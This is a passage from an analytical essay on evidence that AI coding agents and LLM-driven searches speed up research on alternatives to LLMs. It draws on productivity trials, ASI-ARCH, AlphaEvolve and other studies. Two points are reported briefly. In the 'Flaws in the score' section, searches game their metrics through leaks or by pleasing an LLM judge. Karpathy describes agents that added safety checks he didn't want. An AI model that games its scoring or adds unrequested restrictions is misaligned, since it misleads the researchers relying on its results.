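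These developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The robot experiment is a small new project, so the 19% is weak evidence about it. The trial may also have missed new projects. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls not submitting large, open-ended new projects because they were harder to package as tasks, even though AI might have helped more with them.

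Much of the other evidence on AI coding consists of people's estimates of their own speed-up, so the gap between what people believed and what they recorded is a reason to be cautious about that evidence too.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the result unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several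 agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the speed-up at 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% depending on the context. If the 18% is right, coding goes 1.22 times as fast and, by Amdahl's law, a project that is 40% coding goes only 1.08 times as fast. The calculations in the previous section assumed that coding goes 5 times as fast.

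*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, tracking 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a package of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product.) Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted whatever changed for everybody in the same month. Its main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

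Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Two stricter statistical methods give factors of only about 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue, however, that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard the company, which paid for unlimited use of the tools, as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

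### Why more code need not mean more research

Turning a pull request into a product that people use takes more work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

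| Output per developer | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also grew in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) likewise estimates that AI writes 29% of US programmers' Python functions but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

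Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that people still have to do the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which is half the value that corresponds to Amdahl's law. With this kind of formula, making coding 5 times faster in a project that is 40% coding gives a total speed-up of 1.18 instead of 1.47. But the lower figure assumes that everyone keeps doing the same job. In a company, programmers may have time to spare while reviewers are overloaded. A researcher working alone can use the time she saves on coding to think, so Amdahl's law probably fits her better.

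A researcher can also skip the checking, as the company in He and colleagues' study partly did. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not obviously collapse. But users complain when a company's software breaks, whereas a bug that makes an experiment's result wrong may go unnoticed until another group fails to reproduce it.

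More code can also lead researchers to run more experiments that aren't worth running. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said in January 2026 that the main effect of using agents for most of his programming was that he did more, including some things he would otherwise not have bothered with. Additional experiments help a researcher if they test serious alternatives, but running the same weak idea on twenty more simulated robots does not bring AGI closer.

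Anthropic's figures need the same caution. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share doesn't measure time saved, since an engineer might spend as long directing and checking Claude as she used to spend writing code. Lines of code merged per engineer per day were 8 times their 2024 level, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The fourfold gain in its staff survey is a better measure because it concerns output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. But it is a self-estimate from 130 people at a company that sells the tool, and they were comparing their output with what they would produce without any AI.

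### Code that looks like nothing in the training data

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding agents had been of little use on nanochat, his program for building a small ChatGPT clone from start to finish. The program is about 8,000 lines long and took a bit more than a month to write. When eight chips train a model together, they must combine the corrections that each one computes. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine. The agents kept recommending the standard component, added safety checks he didn't want and called outdated functions. "It's just not net useful," he said. He preferred autocomplete, because he could go to the right place in the code and type a few letters to show what he meant.

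He did find agents useful for boilerplate and for rewriting one part of the program in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. For the rewrite, he had a Python version he fully understood and tests to compare the two.

These cases suggest that agents help more with code that is unfamiliar to the researcher than with code that is unfamiliar to the agent. The training data includes plenty of Rust, so the agent could fill gaps in Karpathy's knowledge. With the custom routine, Karpathy had knowledge that the agent lacked, as METR's developers did in their own projects. A new RL algorithm involves both kinds of code. The researcher may never have used the simulator's interface, but thousands of public programs use it. Her update rule is new, so no public code contains it.

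Coding agents had trouble with nanochat, a language model made from well-known parts, because those parts were arranged in an unusual way. So a researcher who replaces gradient-based training with a learning rule taken from the cortex should expect agents to keep putting gradients back in. Researchers working on JEPA or RL should have this problem less often because they use mostly standard deep learning tools.

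Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 he noticed he was delegating 80% of his code to agents and writing 20% himself, the reverse of his earlier split. Willison (2026) quotes him saying in February that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He still complained in January of subtle conceptual errors and bloated code, and in February he said that agents still needed human judgement, taste and ideas, according to The Decoder. In May, he joined Anthropic. TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic* reports that he is building a team there that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. His more recent praise therefore comes from someone with a stake in the product, although he changed his mind before he joined.

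One of Karpathy's later projects had a bug that didn't cause a crash. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O’Shei, 2026) describes how he spent seven hours with Claude Opus 5.5 building a map of the United States from the public data of 31 federal agencies. The agent wrote 45,000 lines of code and silently left out a few states and territories. A few missing contact forces in a simulator would be much harder to notice than a missing state, which anyone who knows the country can spot.

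A larger-scale study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Either way, the result is more encouraging for a researcher starting a new codebase than for a group maintaining a fifteen-year-old brain simulator.

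Benchmarks on research code show fast progress on standard tasks. CORE-Bench, described above, supplies each paper's code, so it tests whether an agent can run an existing method, not whether it can write a new one. MLE-Bench consists of 75 past data-science competitions, including some on images and signals. Clark reports that the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Most of the skills it tests, such as cleaning data and choosing among known models, carry over to work outside LLMs. But a competition supplies the data and the scoring, which a researcher with a custom simulator has to create, and an agent can do well in competitions using methods it has seen many times.

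### Would small teams gain the most?

Much research on alternatives to LLMs uses models that train in minutes on one chip, so it is limited more by programming time than by computing power. A large laboratory can assign five engineers to a promising idea, while a theorist working alone may leave it untested for years because building a proper test would take months. If programming is 60% of the theorist's work and a language model makes it 5 times faster, the whole project goes 1.92 times faster, compared with 1.47 times if programming is 40% of the work.

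Some evidence suggests that people who program little gain the most. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by 86% among managers and by 27% to 42% among engineers, depending on rank. Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects among less active developers, and the study of Python functions suggests that programmers who use AI move more readily into new kinds of software. Agents are also cheap compared with engineers. By April 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study was spending an average of $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, with no limit on use.

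Sceptics reply that this research is limited by ideas, not by typing speed. They argue that a person has perhaps one good enough idea in a lifetime, after years of struggling with a problem, and that ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. They add that the more original an idea is, the fewer similar examples an agent will have seen.

Even so, faster coding would help with a backlog of untested ideas. Suppose the researcher has six ideas a year worth testing and needs three months to test each. She tests four and leaves two untested. An agent that halves the time per test would give her time for eight tests, so she could test all six ideas, 50% more than before. A faster agent would not help further unless she also had more ideas. She may well get more by running more tests, because researchers often get the idea for their next experiment from one that failed, and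 the sceptics' argument leaves this out. But the supply of ideas seems unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of tests.

The backlog of untested ideas probably differs between fields. LeCun's six-module design has parts that few people have tried to build, and a coding agent could help with those right away. Neuroscience also has many untested theories, and Byrnes counts dozens about the layers of the cortex. An agent could turn many of them into programs within weeks, but these would just be more toy models unless someone specified what a simulated piece of cortex must do to count as a success.

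### What further scaling would add

Some future gains do not depend on better models. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers became about 12% more productive when they first adopted AI, and most of the later gain was associated with accumulated use. The effect on productivity was a factor of 1.51 after three months with the tools and 1.99 after nine. If part of this growth comes from practice and from reorganising work around the agents, researchers who have just started using agents would keep getting faster even without better LLMs.

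But models improved during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they added a fictitious model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. Demirer and colleagues, however, found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models matter. The 16 developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI, while the ten who returned for the second took 18% less time. Better models, better tools, practice, the selection of developers and tasks, and chance in such a small sample could each account for part of the difference.

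Amdahl's law limits how much more a project can gain from faster coding. If coding takes up a share f of the work when done by hand, and today's agents already make it s times as fast, then even instant coding can speed up the whole project only by a further factor of (1−f+f/s)/(1−f). The table gives this limit for a few values, including s = 1.2, about the speed-up METR's returning developers recorded, and s = 4, the speed-up Anthropic's staff reported for their work as a whole.

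| Share of the work that is coding | Ceiling if today's agents make coding 1.2 times as fast | Ceiling if 2 times as fast | Ceiling if 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.38 |

The speedup reaches a doubling in only one case, where the project is mostly programming and today's agents help very little. The more today's agents already help, the less a better coding assistant can add. If Anthropic's fourfold figure is right, further scaling would speed up a coding-heavy project by at most 38%, as long as the agents only code.

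Better models could still change which tasks she can hand over. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. At 76%, she has to check everything, and checking a simulator can take nearly as long as writing it. If an agent were right 99.9% of the time, she could reasonably stop checking most of the code. In a talk summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that models improve fastest on tasks whose results can be checked reliably, because such tasks give a clearer training signal. Crashes and slow code are easy to check for reliably. It is harder to detect a wrong sign that only makes a new algorithm learn a little worse, so she will probably have to keep looking for those bugs herself for longer.

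## Automated search for architectures and learning algorithms

The researcher with the walking robot had one idea and needed help testing it. If every test ends in a number that a computer can calculate, an LLM can supply the ideas too, and a program can try hundreds of them while she does something else. The search is a loop:

1. Put at least one working program into a pool, along with its score.
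2. Pick a program from the pool, usually one with a high score.
3. Show it to an LLM together with some earlier results, and ask for a changed version.
4. Run the changed version. If it defines a neural network, train a small copy of the network for a short time.
5. Record a proxy score, a cheap measurement that stands in for the result one cares about. A common choice is the loss of the small model, which measures how badly it predicts.
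6. Add the new version to the pool if it scores well enough, and return to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

Researchers ran similar searches long before LLMs. Conventional neural architecture search can only combine parts that people have specified in advance, whereas an LLM can propose anything that can be written as code. However, the pool of candidate programs can fill up with near copies of one good program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), Google DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve avoids this with evolutionary techniques that balance programs' scores against variety in features such as length.

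Before the loop can start, a person has to write an initial program, a description of the problem, and the code that computes the score. This can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

### ASI-ARCH and its 105 architectures

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such a loop to look for better versions of linear attention. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by updating a fixed-size summary after each word. The system, ASI-ARCH, started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

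In each round, ASI-ARCH took one of its ten best designs as the parent and showed an LLM four others from the top 50. It added relevant notes from a library of about 150 entries, which Xu and colleagues had distilled from about 100 papers. The LLM then wrote the code for a new design and explained its motivation.

ASI-ARCH judged novelty twice. Before training, it looked up the five earlier designs with the most similar motivations, and an LLM decided whether the new one was a real innovation or a superficial variant. This compared the design only with ASI-ARCH's own history, so something already published elsewhere could pass. After training, an LLM rated the design's novelty relative to DeltaNet, along with its elegance, complexity and efficiency. That rating made up a third of the overall score:

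Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + LLM rating]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in test accuracy. The function σ flattens large values, so a huge improvement on one measure cannot outweigh everything else.

| Stage | Model size (parameters) | Training text | Designs trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
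| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 "state of the art" |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | Best one 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

"State of the art" here refers to results in Xu and colleagues' own test of models with 340 million parameters. All 105 designs beat DeltaNet, which got 41.2% of the test questions right, and its successor Gated DeltaNet, which got 42.1%. The best design got 44.6%. Even the models in the final test were smaller than GPT-2.

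In that final test, the best design averaged 52.0% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Xu and colleagues correctly describe its gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but its lead over Mamba2 is only 0.63 points. They give one score per model, without error margins. Gated DeltaNet, which had beaten DeltaNet at both smaller sizes, finished 0.58 points behind it in the final test, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one set of yes-or-no questions. If one benchmark can move the average that much, a 0.63-point lead is weak evidence of a better architecture.

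The five finalists also train more slowly than DeltaNet, processing 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second, and need up to twice the memory. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the finalists used more computing time to get their gains.

The search seems to be repeatable. Xu and colleagues repeated it twice with a different LLM, stopping at 120 results, and the two runs improved at nearly the same rate. They also had the system derive design rules from the 105 winning architectures and apply those rules to three other efficient architectures. GLA gained 2.05 points at 340 million parameters, while Mamba2 and HGRN2 gained only 0.35 and 0.14. The group ran all these tests itself, and no outside group seems to have replicated the results, although the code and designs are public.

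### Faster versions of known programs

Searches that only try to make a program faster have produced the clearest benefits so far. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. For research, the saving in staff time may matter more, since optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

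Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up a small training program belongs to the same category. Speed is a good score because a computer can time a program and check that its results are still right. People working on JEPA, RL or simulations of the cortex also have slow programs, so this kind of search should help them too, but only by making their existing methods faster.

AlphaEvolve has also found new mathematics, including a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the best previous method, from 1969. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. So an LLM-driven search can go beyond what people have published, at least when the score it optimizes is exactly what researchers want to improve.

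Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) applies a simplified loop to training a small language model. An agent makes one change to the training script, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Otherwise it restores the old version, so the pool always contains just one program. Wijaya (2026) points out in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* that researchers using this setup cannot tell whether an improvement came from a new architecture or from better settings, such as the learning rate.

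### Searches outside language

Wijaya separated the two effects in 3,106 experiments, nearly all with small transformers of roughly 8.6 million parameters. Each model learned English text, proteins, or drug-like molecules written as strings of characters in SMILES notation. One group of agents could change anything in the training script, and another could change only the settings. A third group of runs used no LLM and picked architectures at random.

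On English, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement. On molecules, agents that could change only the settings did better than those that could change everything, probably because the standard design was already good enough and trying others wasted experiments. The agents' advantage over random choice was statistically significant for molecules but not for English, though with only three to five runs per group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

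Wijaya then tested the agents' 41 discoveries on the other kinds of data, and all of them worked with less than 1% loss in performance. Wijaya concludes from this that the agents found different designs because they happened to try things in a different order. But 1% is a lenient threshold. On proteins, all the groups were within 0.3% of each other, so even the unimproved starting design would have passed. Two of the four changes that helped everywhere, grouped-query attention and gated layers, were already well established in language models, so the agents mostly carried known ideas over to molecules.

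Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, combined an LLM with a conventional search. In their system, AgentNAS, the LLM designs a complete network, marks up to 20 places where parts could be exchanged, and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary evolutionary search then tries up to 160 of the possible combinations, which can number as many as 8²⁰, or about a billion billion. The 17 test tasks included heart recordings, satellite images, fluid flow and predicting the outcome of chess games. AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of them, though the main comparison used only one run per task.

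On ten tasks, the LLM's first network already beat the best published result. Jeong and colleagues did not tell the LLM what kind of data it had for seven of the 17 tasks. It could run code to inspect the data, but it identified the subject only for the chess task. The knowledge of architectures that LLMs have gained from the research literature therefore seems useful well outside text.

In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to tune a model much less like an LLM, a spiking neural network. Its artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do. It learns without the gradients that deep learning uses, by a local rule that adjusts each connection according to the timing of the pulses at its two ends. The tuning raised accuracy on handwritten digits by 13 percentage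 points on the standard dataset MNIST and by 6 on a smaller one.

But Moloshnikov and colleagues fixed the spiking network's input, connections and learning rule, and let the agents rewrite only the decoder, the last step, which turns the neurons' activity into a digit. The original decoder chose the digit whose neuron had fired most often. So this is a useful improvement to a brain-like system, but it adds nothing to our understanding of how such a system could learn.

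### A search that found a learning algorithm without an LLM

DeepMind researchers, including David Silver, have automated the discovery of a learning rule without using an LLM (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Nature, 2025).

An RL algorithm is a rule for updating an agent's behaviour and predictions after each batch of experience. People normally write this rule as a formula. Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in the agent's predictions, actions and rewards and outputs targets for the agent to learn towards. They trained many agents this way in many games and used gradients to adjust the meta-network so that the agents earned more reward. Training an algorithm through its effect on learners is called meta-learning.

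The resulting rule outperformed all existing hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and did well on other benchmarks that were not used in the search. People still chose the games, the deep networks and the general form of the agent's predictions, but did not specify what some of those predictions should mean.

An LLM edits the text of a program and can't calculate beforehand whether an edit will help. Meta-learning adjusts a network's weights and can use the gradient to calculate which direction is better, so it needs no knowledge of the RL literature. However, the rule it finds is encoded in weights that researchers have to reverse-engineer, while an LLM produces a program they can read. If meta-learning is the best way to find new RL algorithms, better LLMs would mainly help by writing and debugging the surrounding code.

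### Do LLMs keep proposing the same things?

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, argue that LLMs are biased towards patterns seen in training. The team ran searches for small image-recognition networks, starting from one that got 24.2% of images right after a single pass through the training data. In one experiment, each step replaced one module of the network with another, and they compared letting the LLM make the choices with making them at random.

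| Where to make the swap | Which module to use | Best accuracy after 100 designs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM decides | LLM picks from 8 random options | 30.0% |
| LLM picks from 5 random options | LLM picks from 8 random options | 30.1% |
| Random | LLM picks from 8 random options | 34.3% |
| Random | Random | 35.6% |

In the experiment by Yoshimura and colleagues, results were better when the LLM decided less. The evidence for the explanation is indirect, because they measured accuracy and not how similar the LLM's proposals were to each other. They give no error margins for this experiment and describe the search process as very noisy. They also used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current LLMs.

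The names of ASI-ARCH's designs provide some more direct evidence of clustering. More than half of the 105 winners have "Gate" in their names, and a few are so similar that the LLM gave them the same name. When Xu and colleagues had an LLM trace where each component came from, it attributed 49% to the human literature, 45% to ASI-ARCH's own earlier experiments and only 7% to original ideas. However, the designs that scored worse contained more unusual ideas, including some borrowed from physics. So part of the clustering comes from selecting high-scoring designs, and gates may simply work well.

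Jeong and colleagues also found that LLMs improve a design quickly and then stop making progress. Switching to a conventional search at that point produced further gains. Yoshimura and colleagues solved the problem similarly, by letting an algorithm choose the general direction of each change and leaving the details to the LLM.

Neither remedy needs a better LLM. In Yoshimura and colleagues' full system, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% and the 32-billion-parameter model 40.0%. The difference is probably noise, and it is no evidence that larger models do better. Moloshnikov and colleagues found that detailed instructions bring weaker LLMs closer to stronger ones. All five LLMs that Jeong and colleagues tried could design a first network, although the weaker ones sometimes failed to build a usable set of alternatives.

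A faster LLM would also help little. In Yoshimura and colleagues' longer experiments, the LLM took about a minute per proposal, while training the proposed network took 60 to 150 minutes. So for searches as tightly structured as these, today's models already seem good enough, and scaling them further would help less than adding chips. Better LLMs could matter more in searches that give them greater freedom, but these studies provide little evidence about that.

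### What small models can tell us about large ones

The loop is affordable only because it trains small models for a short time, which means it may pick the wrong winners. Suppose the loss of design A is 4.0 at 20 million parameters and falls in proportion to N^(−0.05) as the number of parameters N grows. Design B starts at 4.1 but falls slightly faster, as N^(−0.06). B overtakes A when

(N / 20 million)^0.01 = 4.1/4.0

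which happens at about 240 million parameters. A search that tests only at 20 million would throw B away, although B is the better choice for any large model.

A similar problem would have made the transformer easy to underrate. In the 2020 scaling paper mentioned earlier, transformers pulled further ahead of LSTMs as models grew, largely because they make better use of words far back in the text. Transformers were already ahead in small models, but a small lead is easy to miss in a small-scale test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that similarly show algorithms improving much faster at large scale than at small scale.

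Wijaya checked the five-minute test by training 20 different architectures for both five minutes and two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation between them. That is enough to recognise a big improvement, but not to choose between two similar designs.

ASI-ARCH's published scores allow a similar comparison between model sizes. HyenaMAFR had the highest test accuracy at 20 million parameters, 4.1 points above Gated DeltaNet, but its lead over Gated DeltaNet was only 1.3 points at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had been unremarkable at 20 million. Only one of the top ten designs at 20 million was also in the top ten at 340 million. The top ten at 20 million averaged 43.45% when tested at 340 million, the same as the average for all 105 designs.

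Chance can explain much of this. At the small size, ASI-ARCH used 500 questions from each benchmark, and the published accuracies are averages over seven benchmarks. With 3,500 questions in total, the score of a model that gets 37% right has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and their errors were independent, the luckiest would still score almost three points above average. The real figure is somewhat lower because the designs probably tend to get the same questions right.

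The small models could still be used to identify plausible designs, but not to rank them. Among the 105 designs, the ten with the lowest training loss at 20 million parameters averaged a loss of 3.425 at 340 million, compared with 3.448 for the ten with the highest. The exploration stage had already removed the designs that did worse than DeltaNet.

This problem could be worse for some of the alternatives to LLMs. An algorithm for the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton want might learn very well over years but look no better than other algorithms after five minutes. The searcher would need a short test that predicts how well an algorithm will learn over years, and nobody has shown that such a test exists.

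### Flaws in the score

A search also finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In a language model, the simplest way is to let information about the next word leak into the prediction. ASI-ARCH therefore discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At the 340-million-parameter stage, it also changes the later words of a text and checks that the model's internal activity for the earlier words stays the same.

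The 10% rule is sensible if one expects small improvements. But it would also discard a real breakthrough large enough to trigger it, because the program treats a result that good as a leak. Anyone using such a search to look for a successor to the transformer would have to check these cases by hand.

ASI-ARCH's LLM rating has a different weakness. The rating kept rising late in the search, when the flattened loss and accuracy terms had almost stopped. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the designs were becoming more principled. It could also mean that the system was learning what the LLM judge scores highly, and the rating alone can't distinguish the two.

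People can catch such problems by testing the winners on data the search didn't use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers had AlphaEvolve design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between a simple probe and the best possible performance. But results on held-out data lagged behind the score it was optimising, so the researchers typically ran a small search, worked out what had gone wrong, corrected the setup and started a larger search.

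JEPA shows how badly an obvious score can fail outside language modelling. The natural choice would be the error in the embeddings that the system predicts. But an encoder that gives every input the same embedding makes prediction trivial. It gets a perfect score and has learned nothing about the world. A useful search would have to score something else, such as how often a robot succeeds with the learned model, and that takes longer to measure. RL has an easier time here because a game already provides a reward. (Whether LLMs can help where no good score exists at all is a question for the next section.)

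### How far from LLMs the discoveries reach

Section 1 sorted alternatives into three grades of distance from LLMs, based on whether they change the architecture, the training objective or data, or the learning method itself. The relevant grade here is that of the part the search could change, which can be lower than the grade of the system around it.

| Search | What it could change | What people fixed | Grade of the change |
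|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | Low-level code | The model and how it learns | None |
| ASI-ARCH | The attention layer | Text data, next-word prediction, gradient training | 1 |
| Wijaya's agents | Architecture and training settings | Data and next-token prediction | 1, partly on data other than text |
| AgentNAS | The network and its training settings | Data and the measure of success | 1, on data other than text |
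| Moloshnikov and colleagues' agents | The decoder | The spiking network and its learning rule | None, inside a grade 3 system |
| DeepMind's meta-learning | The RL learning rule | Deep networks, gradient training, the games | 2, without an LLM |

Every new design an LLM proposed in these searches is at grade 1 or below. The only search that reached grade 2 used meta-learning, and none reached grade 3.

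This doesn't prove that LLMs can't go further, because most of the researchers didn't let them try. ASI-ARCH's instructions, for example, call for bold changes but require the LLM to keep the layer's inputs, outputs and core parameters. Moloshnikov and colleagues could have let their agents rewrite the spiking network's learning rule. The rule would probably fit in a short piece of code, and measuring accuracy on handwritten digits takes little compute.

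That experiment would be a good test of whether automated search can help with brain-like methods, but it would need strict rules. Even for the decoder, Moloshnikov and colleagues had to forbid the agents from using backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in deep learning. If an LLM could change anything and were scored only on correct digits, it would probably turn the spiking network into an ordinary one, since ordinary networks have been very good at reading digits for decades.

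## Whether language models could devise a new method themselves

In the searches described above, people chose the goal and wrote the program that scored the results. A good enough LLM might do both, as human researchers do. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, made this case in Transformer's July 2026 article. LLMs stop learning when developers freeze their parameters, and more scaling may never fix that. But Marblestone argued that a scaled-up LLM could design a different system that keeps learning. "It might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher," he said.

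Marblestone doubts that LLMs will devise a new method soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for them to leave their own paradigm, meaning the architecture, training objective and kind of data that most AI research now shares. According to Transformer, others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

Byrnes expects LLMs to help people find the next paradigm, but only as tools. In *Foom & Doom 1* he puts them in the same category as PyTorch (a free library for writing deep learning programs), arXiv (a website where researchers post papers before peer review) and Google.

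His claim is about who comes up with the ideas, not how much time the tools save. AI research would be much slower without PyTorch or Google, so LLMs could double its pace even if they were only tools of this kind. But PyTorch is only useful once a person has an idea to try, and Marblestone's argument requires an LLM that can come up with the idea itself.

If an LLM could ever invent a new paradigm, most of the gain would be due to further scaling. No LLM has done this yet, so nearly all of the possible gain is still to come. Today's models already provide some of the possible gain from faster coding, which limits what better models can add there.

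### Building on a new idea

Byrnes's doubts are based on where an LLM stores its knowledge. Most of it is in the parameters, which are fixed after training, so anything the model discovers later has to fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes gives the example of the scheme, a foundational concept in modern algebraic geometry. He allows that an LLM with the right background might come up with such a concept, but he doubts that it could then work with the concept for months and build further concepts on it. A mathematician who does this gradually changes her brain, and the new concept becomes as familiar to her as the old ones.

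Byrnes also offers a thought experiment. Humans invented language, science and technology without anyone giving them training data. He predicts that millions of LLMs would not do the same if they spent thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He admits that the example is extreme, and nobody could run it. A commenter on one of Ruthenis's posts has proposed a version that a developer could run. The developer would leave everything about general relativity out of the training data, give the finished model one textbook on it, and set it research tasks that a competent graduate student could do after reading the book.

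Developers could get around frozen parameters by training each new model on what the last one learned. For example, a million copies of an LLM could each work for a week, and their developer could add the results to the next model's training data. Human knowledge also accumulates this way, since children start from what earlier generations worked out. Byrnes replies that some of the results would be wrong. He expects the next model to learn the mistakes, become more confident in them and make further mistakes because of them, so the models would get worse over many rounds.

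That would be a serious problem in philosophy, but in AI research, developers could run experiments first and train the next model only on results that held up. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a reliable test exists, and there may not be one for a new learning method.

Some people also doubt that big ideas are different in kind from small ones. If a conceptual breakthrough is a long series of small discoveries, LLMs that make small discoveries and pass them on to their successors will eventually produce one, though perhaps slowly. Nobody has measured whether breakthroughs happen this way.

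### Automating LLM research without leaving it

Ruthenis (2025) thinks LLMs are missing something and describes them as "sleepwalking". In his view, an LLM responds to a mixture of similar problems from its training rather than to the problem in front of it. His evidence is that new models keep failing some simple trick questions while they solve much harder problems. Developers fix each example, but others turn up.

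| Scenario | What happens | Ruthenis's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Current LLMs are generally intelligent and keep improving until they are superintelligent | 5% |
| Impending awakening | LLMs lack something now, but more scaling suddenly supplies it | 10% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | LLMs never become AGI, but they automate research on LLMs | 5% |
| Dead to the world | LLMs never become AGI and cannot automate even LLM research | 80% |

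The 80% also covers milder versions of the sleepwalking singularity, in which LLMs automate their own improvement but the final product is disappointing. Ruthenis says the exact numbers only illustrate what he means by words like "most" and "implausible". If LLMs never become AGI, as we assume here, only the last two rows are possible.

In the sleepwalking singularity, LLMs automate in-paradigm research, which improves language models through known kinds of changes with known measures of success. A program can check whether the loss fell, a benchmark score rose or a proof is valid. If an agent gets stuck, the program discards that attempt and starts another. So the agents don't have to be reliable or original, as long as enough of their attempts succeed.

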